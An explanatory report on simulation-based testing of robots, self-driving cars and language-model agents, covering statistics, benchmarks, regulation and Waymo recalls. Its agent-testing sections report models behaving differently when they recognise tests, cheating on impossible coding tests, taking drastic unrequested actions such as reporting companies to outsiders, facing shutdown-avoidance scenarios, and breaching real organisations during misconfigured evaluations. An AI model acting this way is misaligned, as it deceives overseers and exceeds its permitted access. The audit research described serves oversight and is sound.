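In the real test, a robot arm moved a bucket about 10 centimetres, and cameras measured how far from the target the bucket landed. The "simulators" were made-up probability distributions with no model of the robot. Most banks of these simulators gave smaller errors than plain averaging, but a deliberately skewed bank did not. However, the 90 comparisons came from overlapping runs of 30 tests out of only 119, so at most three of the runs share no tests.

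Mahboob and colleagues also compared their method with their own version of SureSim on a simulated walking robot. With 50 simulations in total, SureSim did worse than plain averaging, but with 3,200 simulation-only runs it did about as well as betting. They acknowledge that the comparison leaves out SureSim's main strength, its guaranteed confidence intervals. They also acknowledge that there is no guarantee of how closely their practical betting method approaches the ideal one.

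### The limit for rare failures

All these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say explicitly that measuring rare, extreme outcomes is a separate task. A real failure either also appears in simulation or is a missed failure, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{missed failure})$$

More simulation can make the first term as precise as anyone likes. Only paired tests say anything about the second. If $n$ random pairs contain no missed failure, the 3/n bound applies to it, and with 95% confidence

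$$P(\text{real failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{simulated failure}) + \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a car crashes once in 10 million simulated journeys, and 10,000 paired journeys contain no missed failure. The bound on the real crash rate is 0.0000001 + 0.0003, or about 3 in 10,000. That is 3,000 times the simulated rate, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Reducing that term to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million paired journeys. We would then no longer need the simulator, because we could draw the same conclusion from 30 million real journeys without a crash.

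Prediction-powered inference can hide this limit if used carelessly. If 100 pairs all pass in both simulated and real tests, every difference is zero, so a formula based on the spread of the differences gives zero uncertainty for the correction, even though the rate of missed failures could be 3%. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also warns against relying on sample averages when failures are rare.

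Several assumptions could lower the bound, including that missed failures happen only in certain situations. If they require a pedestrian near the road, and 1% of journeys include one, the tester can run all 10,000 pairs in such journeys, and the second term falls to 0.01 × 3/10,000, or 3 in a million. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists testing only in dangerous situations and measuring near collisions among the proposals for reducing real tests. The assumption is wrong if the car also fails in situations that nobody considered dangerous.

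Another possible assumption is that the simulator's error has a limit. If simulated and real distances to a pedestrian never differed by more than 2 metres, every simulated pass with more than 2 metres to spare would be a real pass. But in one of the track runs by Fremont and colleagues, the two distances differed by almost 4 metres. Paired tests cannot establish a limit for rare cases. Even if none of $n$ pairs exceeds it, larger errors could still occur in up to about $3/n$ of cases, so the argument for a limit has to come from physics.

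Pairs from earlier versions of a team's software may not show how well the simulator predicts the behavior of a new version. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives an example. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving policy very well, while a new policy does something odd once in 100 million times that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model their confusion, its accuracy with the old policy is no evidence that it can predict that crash. The paper concludes that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

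Finally, engineers can start with a degree of trust in the simulator, based on how they built and checked it, and update that trust with test results. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* recommends developing such a Bayesian method. It can produce a much lower bound, but when failures are rare, a few thousand uneventful pairs hardly change the initial trust, so the answer depends mainly on how well the engineers can justify that trust.

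### Real cars in simulated traffic

Paired tests that focus on dangerous situations need to be staged without hurting anyone. One option is to put a real car on an empty track and surround it with simulated traffic, as Feng and colleagues did in Michigan. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger platform of this kind. It includes 14 automated cars, mannequins, a remotely controlled vehicle with a foam body, simulated traffic, and people in driving simulators whose cars appear in the same virtual scene.

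The platform can make surrounding vehicles more aggressive when the tested car copes well. In one experiment, this raised the share of hazardous moments, defined as those less than 2.5 seconds from a collision, from 2.64% to 5.80%.

A test with three real and three simulated cars revealed a problem that simulation alone had missed because its model of how a car brakes was slightly wrong. In pure simulation, the cars' cooperative software took them through a junction smoothly. On the track, one real car slowed more gently than its simulated counterpart had, and another responded with an emergency stop in the middle of the junction, though no one was at risk.

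A test that mixes real and simulated parts gives real-world evidence only about the real parts. When a safety driver takes over, VP-AutoTest continues the drive in simulation to check whether the software would have coped. In one left turn, the simulated oncoming car slowed down and the software got through. The researchers therefore classed the takeover as inappropriate, although a real driver might not have slowed down.

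Cui and colleagues compared mixed tests with fully real ones in five traffic situations and found correlations of 0.985 to 0.993 between the vehicles' movements. These correlations cannot be used in the saving rule, because they compare points along a path and not the outcomes of separate tests. Before comparing the recordings, the researchers also stretched and compressed them in time to line them up, which can remove the small delays that determine whether two cars collide.

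## Do simulated tests work for language-model agents?

Simulated tests find real faults in language-model agents, but they tend to overstate how well an agent will do with real people. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that doesn't arise in tests of cars and robots.

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by reading files or issuing refunds. It receives information about its surroundings as text, so a tester can simulate them without graphics or physics. Suppose a shop wants to know what its refund agent does when an angry customer demands money that policy forbids, and the agent can open a file containing a manager's password. A year of ordinary logs may contain no such case, but a tester can set one up in minutes with an invented file, a mock refund tool that reports payments without making any,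 and a second language model playing the customer. The two models then respond to each other, like the drivers in an agent-based model.

### Emulated tools and simulated customers

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early design in which no tool really runs. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 writes a plausible result based on the tool's description and the history of the test. GPT-4 also drafted the 144 test cases, which the researchers edited, and judged whether the agent had done anything risky. People who checked the reported failures thought that 68.8% of them could happen with real tools.

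Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. In this benchmark, a language model improvises only the customer. The developers write each task, a policy for the agent to follow, and a database of information such as flights and bookings. The model playing the customer is given written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent's tools change the actual database, and at the end a program compares the final database with the correct result. The current version, τ³-Bench, came out in March 2026, according to Barres, one of its developers. It adds voice calls and questions that require searching company documents. Harbor's *tau3-bench* page lists 375 tasks in four domains.

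Grading an agent by checking a database avoids the risk of misreading the conversation, but the stored answer can be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The others had faults such as wrong passenger details, or answers that required cancelling a flight when the policy forbade it, so an agent that handled them properly would fail. Sierra's new version includes fixes from users, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that τ-bench still contains invalid tasks.

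In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the original τ-bench tasks and asked them whether the agent had succeeded. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures and in about 67% of those it marked as successes, so the program's verdict had almost no relation to the customer's. Either can be wrong, since a customer can be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids, and the program can fail an agent for a solution that the task's author hadn't considered.

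### How simulated customers differ from people

A simulated customer can depart from its instructions, for example by giving the wrong order number. For *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), the benchmark's second version, two people checked each conversation in a sample for such errors, turn by turn. The simulated customers were much more reliable in a new set of telecom tasks, where they had their own tools. The researchers attribute this to the simulated environment, which tightly limited what a customer could do.

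A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Zhou and colleagues compared their human participants with 31 simulated customers. The table shows the results for one of these, which was played by the older model GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
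| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to stay calm when the agent made a mistake. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Testing with the most favourable simulated customer would therefore reveal about two-fifths fewer failures than testing with people. That customer was the most extreme of 31, so chance probably contributed to the gap, but the agent's success rate was also too high with most of the general-purpose models.

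More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. Four models trained specially to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions. In a small experiment, they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

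*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this excessive cooperation "benevolence bias" and describes newer simulators that play manipulative or insistent customers. These simulators are useful for testing hostile encounters, but testing an agent with customers who are merely vague or impatient requires a different simulation.

An accurate average can hide large errors on individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks that an agent using GPT-4o had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed in all five. The agent's average success rate in simulation was therefore 50% by design, and with participants in the United States it was 45.2%. But on the tasks with a 0% success rate in simulation,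 the agent's success rate with people was 30.8%, and on those with a 60% rate in simulation, it was only 39.0%.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they seemed.

The simulated average also matched the results for white speakers of Standard American English much better than those for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained when Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A tester who relied on the simulated average would miss many of the failures that the second group encounters.

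An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two agents' scores are therefore comparable only if the same model played the customer for both.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated customers and then having people complete a smaller set of the tasks. If testers pick that set at random, they can use the paired results to correct the simulated average, as they do for robots.

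Simulated companies are also tidier than real ones. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can build a customer-service agent for a simulated client. Every rule of the client's business appears in a document or is known to the client, and the researchers check that the documents are consistent. This makes it possible to grade the results, but it doesn't test whether the agent would notice a missing or contradictory requirement.

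### Automated audits

Customer-service tests measure whether an agent completes its task, while automated audits check for behaviour that the agent's developers don't want, such as deceiving a user or resisting shutdown. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a general-purpose tool for such audits.

1. A person writes a seed, a short description of a situation. In one, a model that gives financial advice finds a file saying that from tomorrow it must favour high-risk investments, to increase the firm's fees.
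2. A language model called the auditor fills in the details. It writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call.
3. If the tested model refuses or the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

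The third step makes this active probing, though the seeds still limit what it can find. According to Anthropic, models were good at varying a seed but poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch.

In a trial on 14 models with 111 seeds, five models took turns as auditor and judge. As auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the tested model in about 10% of transcripts. GPT-5, as judge, rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic doesn't report how often Petri's judge agrees with people, and it recommends that users review a sample of transcripts by hand.

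In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the tester describes a behaviour instead of a situation. Language models then generate many scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, play the user and tools, and judge the transcripts. The main result is the share of scenarios that score at least 7 out of 10.

The researchers also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Of 11 judge models, Claude Opus 4.1 matched these labels best, with a correlation of 0.86. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92, and the researchers had refined their prompts partly on that model's mistakes. They also tested Bloom on known faults by instructing models to show ten odd habits and hiding the instructions from the auditor and judge. Bloom distinguished nine of these models from ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed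 about as often.

Bloom, which Gupta and colleagues present as a measurement tool, reports a percentage that is not a failure rate in real use, because nobody knows how often the generated situations occur. The percentage also depends on which model serves as the auditor, which plays the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point on one planted habit, while with other auditors they differed by about 6. Bloom can still show that one model misbehaves more often than another when both face the same kinds of scenario and the same auditor.

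Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer in May. The current version includes more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

### Recognising a test

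A language model's training data includes text about tests, so a clue that it is being tested can change its behaviour even if every simulated tool works perfectly. A driving system may detect fewer pedestrians in simulated images, but it has no concept of a test.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported evidence that models behave better when they believe they are being tested. Special training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

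Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reducing these models' awareness of being tested increased their misaligned behaviour. Researchers have found the opposite association in some other models, so testers can't assume that recognising a test always hides failures.

Simple clues can reveal that a conversation is simulated. Anthropic compared messages written by Petri's auditor with real chats and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some simulated messages also carried dates from before the tested model's training data ended, so they could not have come from a live conversation.

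Unrealistic stories may also affect behaviour. In some Petri tests, models found evidence of wrongdoing at a fictional company and tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean, which the files described as safe. Anthropic suspects the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a scandal. If so, a test with the same dramatic cues could produce failures that would be rarer in an ordinary office.

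Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove clues that a scenario is a test. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if one seems implausible, and people rewrote the seeds with more concrete details. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3% relative to the earlier rate. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition of tests to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

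To make opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, the new scenarios introduced them later and among routine material, but some models then overlooked them. Their scores improved on one measure, unrequested high-impact actions, even though they had not noticed an opportunity and declined it. A tester should therefore check that the model noticed the opportunity before counting a pass.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge model an audit next to a transcript of real use and asking which is real. This method does not rely on the tested model's statements. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell audits from real use.

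In five programming scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make a program pass an impossible test without altering the test. The win rate averaged 4.6% with the standard auditor. It rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and program code, though the judge still identified the audit about two times in three. The more realistic versions did not significantly change how often the model cheated, so the artificial details seem to have had little effect on the result for this model and these tasks.

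The rare event being simulated can itself suggest to a model that it is being tested. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the story raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. This problem is particularly difficult for active probing because a password left in plain view next to a shutdown notice looks like a trap, whereas a cyclist at dusk is uncommon but looks just as real. Testers can make the surroundings more realistic, but they can't remove the temptation because the test depends on it.

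Models also sometimes mistake real requests for tests. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from real chats, the models' reasoning mentioned a test about 1% of the time. A model that makes this mistake will behave as it does in tests, so its behaviour in tests and in real use differs less in those cases. The difference is largest when a model recognises tests reliably and rarely mistakes real use for one.

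Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes a newer add-on that runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with its normal instructions and tools. Researchers have combined this with a method that repeatedly revises the auditor's actions using the tested model's criticism. The combination gave the highest win rate for every model they tried, but the rates were still below 50%.

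### Isolating the test

An emulated tool can't cause harm outside the test, because its results are only text a language model made up. Real programs make a test more convincing, but they can also connect to real systems. Petri Dish therefore runs the coding program in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

Mistakes in this separation have already had consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 made a malicious package for PyPI, the public library of Python software, that ran on 15 systems.

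A simulated test is safe only if the agent cannot reach anything real. Before the agent starts, the tester should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox to confirm that the connection is blocked, and check that any passwords there do not work elsewhere. A blocked connection may reveal to the agent that it is being tested, but the tester can provide simulated websites inside the sandbox to answer the agent's requests.

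## Do developers and regulators accept simulated evidence?

Regulators accept simulated evidence about cars and medical devices, but only as part of a larger body of evidence and only if the developer can show that the simulator is good enough for the purpose. Under these rules, regulators can check the simulator more easily than the choice of situations to simulate. In 2026, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet more than once over ordinary hazards such as floods and roadworks.

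### Rules for automated cars

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. It includes physical situations such as another vehicle cutting in, or a stationary obstacle appearing when the vehicle ahead changes lane. It also has a part on assessing the credibility of the "virtual toolchain", all the simulation software that produces a result. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the system under test. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-related occurrences from real use.

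The United Nations adopted similar rules on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Auditors check how the company manages safety, and the company must keep monitoring its vehicles in use. UN officials call this a multi-pillar approach. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Simulation, for example, covers far more situations than track tests, which can expose errors in the simulator.

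The rules base approval on a safety case written by the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Simulated results can support some of the argument's claims, but the rules set no simulation score that guarantees approval.

The UN adopted two versions of the rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while the Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This may explain why reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM gives a date about a month after adoption, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

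Some details were still unsettled in the second half of 2026. Officials had planned to discuss draft guidance on interpreting both versions in September, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. A workshop in May had discussed extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists what the participants still had to agree on, including uncertainties, safety margins and the skills that auditors need, which are among the hardest parts of judging a simulator.

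### Rules for medical devices

In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration published its final guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical-device applications. Under the guidance, the amount of evidence needed depends on the risk of relying on the model. That risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

If a company uses the simulated mammograms in M-SYNTH only to choose which radiation doses to study in patients, an error in the simulation will probably waste some time. If the company uses them instead of a study in patients, the same error could put software that misses tumours into hospitals, so the company would need much stronger evidence that the simulation is right.

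The guidance covers models built from physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It could therefore apply to M-SYNTH's simulated X-rays, but not to a neural network that has learned to generate mammograms from examples.

### A credibility assessment, step by step

The European and American rules differ in detail but cover similar questions. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car stops before hitting a cyclist standing in the lane.

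1. **Define the intended use.** The simulator will cover speeds of 30 to 50 km/h on dry asphalt in daylight. Its results will replace most of the track tests, so an error could have serious consequences.

2. **Verify the code.** This step checks whether the program solves its own equations correctly, whether or not those equations describe a real car. A car that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant rate $a$ stops after

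$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and a braking rate of 7 m/s², the exact stopping distance is 14 metres. A simple program that assumes constant speed within each time step gives 14.7 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 14.07 metres with steps of 0.01 seconds. The error shrinks tenfold with the step, as it should for this method, and the engineers would look for a bug if it didn't.

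3. **Validate against physical tests.** The engineers brake a real car 20 times from the same speed, and it stops after 14.6 metres on average. The simulator is therefore 0.6 metres too optimistic. They had set a limit of 1 metre beforehand, so the result is acceptable, provided they did not use the same 20 runs to tune the simulator. They also compare the moment at which the software detects a real dummy and a simulated one, and find that real detection comes up to 0.1 seconds later.

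4. **Estimate the uncertainty.** A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres. Tyres and road surfaces also vary, and if the braking rate falls to 6.5 m/s², the car needs another 1.1 metres. With the error of 0.6 metres, the total is 3.1 metres. The engineers therefore count a simulated run as a pass only if the car stops more than 3.1 metres short of the cyclist.

5. **State the limits.** The physical tests say nothing about wet roads. If standing water halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 28 metres, but a simulator without a model of water will still return 14. The manufacturer has to write down that its results do not apply there.

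The fifth step is easy to neglect because a simulator produces a result for almost any input. *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), made before the UN adopted its rules, would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

Braking is also easier to validate than camera images, because there is a formula for stopping distance but none for how a cyclist in front of headlights should look on camera. The engineers can validate simulated images only by comparing them with real ones. A margin based on 20 similar tests may be too small for an unusual case, such as the near miss at GoMentum, where the simulation was off by 3.9 metres.

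A perfect result in all five steps would show that the simulator can be trusted for certain situations, but the manufacturer could still have simulated the wrong ones.

### How Waymo divides its evidence

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that when Waymo expands its service, it uses closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. Waymo also runs simulations alongside both, which now include scenes from the Waymo World Model.

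In 2022, Waymo published a method for testing how its cars avoid collisions that combines real driving data, track tests and simulation. Its engineers collect dangerous situations from human crash data, the company's own test drives and expert knowledge. They stage some of these on a test track and record what the car's sensors detect. The scored tests all run in simulation, built from the track recordings, recordings of real driving or simulated sensor data. The cars are meant to outperform a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road.

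Waymo bases these tests on data from test tracks and public roads, but gets the results from simulation. This is sensible because nobody can stage thousands of near-collisions with real vehicles. But the tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts and that need an urgent response, so even perfect results would show nothing about how the system handles a flooded road or a closed lane. Waymo has other tests for other hazards, but it has published less about which situations they include.

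### The flood recall

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or a restriction on where the car may drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May. Floodwater from a creek swept the car away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

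The car had detected the hazard but wrongly decided to continue, so a component test that showed its perception software pictures of flooded roads might have found no fault. A closed-loop test could reveal the mistake, but only with an oracle that counts driving into deep water as a failure. If the simulator did not model the force of the water and the oracle checked only for collisions, the car would have passed the test even after driving slowly into a creek.

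San Antonio had already provided a warning. On 4 April, another empty Waymo car had got stuck in high water there, WSOC-TV reports, but the recall report's chronology begins with the event of 20 April. (The recall concerns higher-speed roads, and the first car may have been on a slower street.)

On the day the creek swept the car away, Waymo temporarily restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. NHTSA reminded the company in a letter that it still had to describe a final remedy. In May, Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

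### The construction-zone recalls

The June recall concerned cars that entered closed parts of freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events and two possible causes of the defect: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The table also lists the events that followed in November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
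|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June |
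| 5 November | Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame | California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways from 11 November |

The 13 events in the June report happened on only three days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a layout of cones that causes an error in one car is likely to cause it in others. Human drivers make more varied mistakes. A fleet's journeys are therefore not fully independent trials, and a million miles past the same few construction sites is weaker evidence than a million miles past many different ones. This repetition also helps testers, because a simulation of one such site should reproduce the failure repeatedly.

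Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June. After the November events, it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports no collisions or injuries in those events. A second recall filed on the same day concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Together, the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

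An earlier fix may also have fallen short. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA had begun investigating after a media report about one such car. In November 2026 it opened another inquiry, this time into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

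A developer who checks a fix mainly on the situations that prompted it can expect repeated failures like these. The new software can pass a simulated copy of the Phoenix ramps and still fail at a site with different cones, as the retrained AlexNet failed on new objects. The recall reports do not describe how Waymo tested its fixes, so it is unknown whether this happened there.

### What had Waymo simulated?

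The recalls are good evidence that systems tested extensively in simulation can still fail on ordinary hazards once in service. Floods, roadworks and school buses are familiar to any driver and would have been easy to think of when writing test scenarios.

They are poor evidence about why simulation didn't prevent the failures. In both the flood report and the June construction report, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, and neither report mentions simulation. At least four explanations fit the flood:

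- Waymo had never simulated a flooded fast road.
- It had, but the simulator made the water harmless, so the result was a missed failure.
- It had simulated floods accurately, but not the combination of depth, speed and road layout that caused the failure.
- A simulated car had driven into the water, and the oracle or an engineer had judged this acceptable.

Each explanation would require a different fix. Adding flood scenarios would not help if the oracle accepts driving through floods, and improving the oracle would not help if the simulator lacks realistic water.

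Recalls also give a biased picture of simulation, because they include only the faults that weren't caught before release. If Waymo's simulations caught 99 similar faults, outsiders would not see them. The recalls also don't contradict Waymo's low rate of serious crashes, because cars that enter an empty closed lane and leave it again don't add to the crash count, and the company's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. According to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026), Waymo regards recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology.

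### Who should choose the tests?

If developers discover faults by testing on public roads, the people on those roads bear the risk. The closed lanes near Burlingame were part of an active construction site, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the workers and equipment in such zones as a reason for its ban. Simulation lets testers drive a car with a suspected fault towards workers behind cones without endangering anyone. Anyone who rejects simulated evidence because simulators are imperfect needs to offer another way to find such faults before they hurt somebody.

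The developer usually owns the simulator, chooses the scenarios and writes the oracle, which decides whether the system passes each test. Even an honest developer may miss a hazard, because engineers who forgot about floods when they designed a car are likely to forget about them again when they design its tests. The developer also has a commercial interest in passing. Outsiders who see only the final pass rate cannot tell whether the car is safe or the tests were easy.

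The UN approach deals with part of this problem by letting an independent assessor run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), these tests may be virtual, as long as they stay within what the toolchain can do. The assessor may use the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety case to choose the scenarios. This helps the assessor find weak points, but if the assessor uses no other sources, the tests will omit any hazard missing from the safety case. Tests run in the manufacturer's own simulator will also repeat any errors it contains.

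A fully independent tester would need a detailed model of the car's sensors, which companies treat as a trade secret, and would know less than the developer about where the software is weak. It may be more practical to let the developer run the simulator while an outside assessor chooses the cases. The assessor could keep some scenarios secret until the day of the test, pick random tests that the car passed in simulation to repeat on a track, and plant a known fault to see whether the developer's search finds it. MetaFine already applies part of this idea to robots.

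California now has to make such a judgement about Waymo. Its ban will stay in place until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The ban also covers driverless tests on freeways, though CBS News reports that Waymo will continue testing there with specialists behind the wheel. In its public statements, the department asks for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but doesn't specify how much of that evidence may come from simulation.
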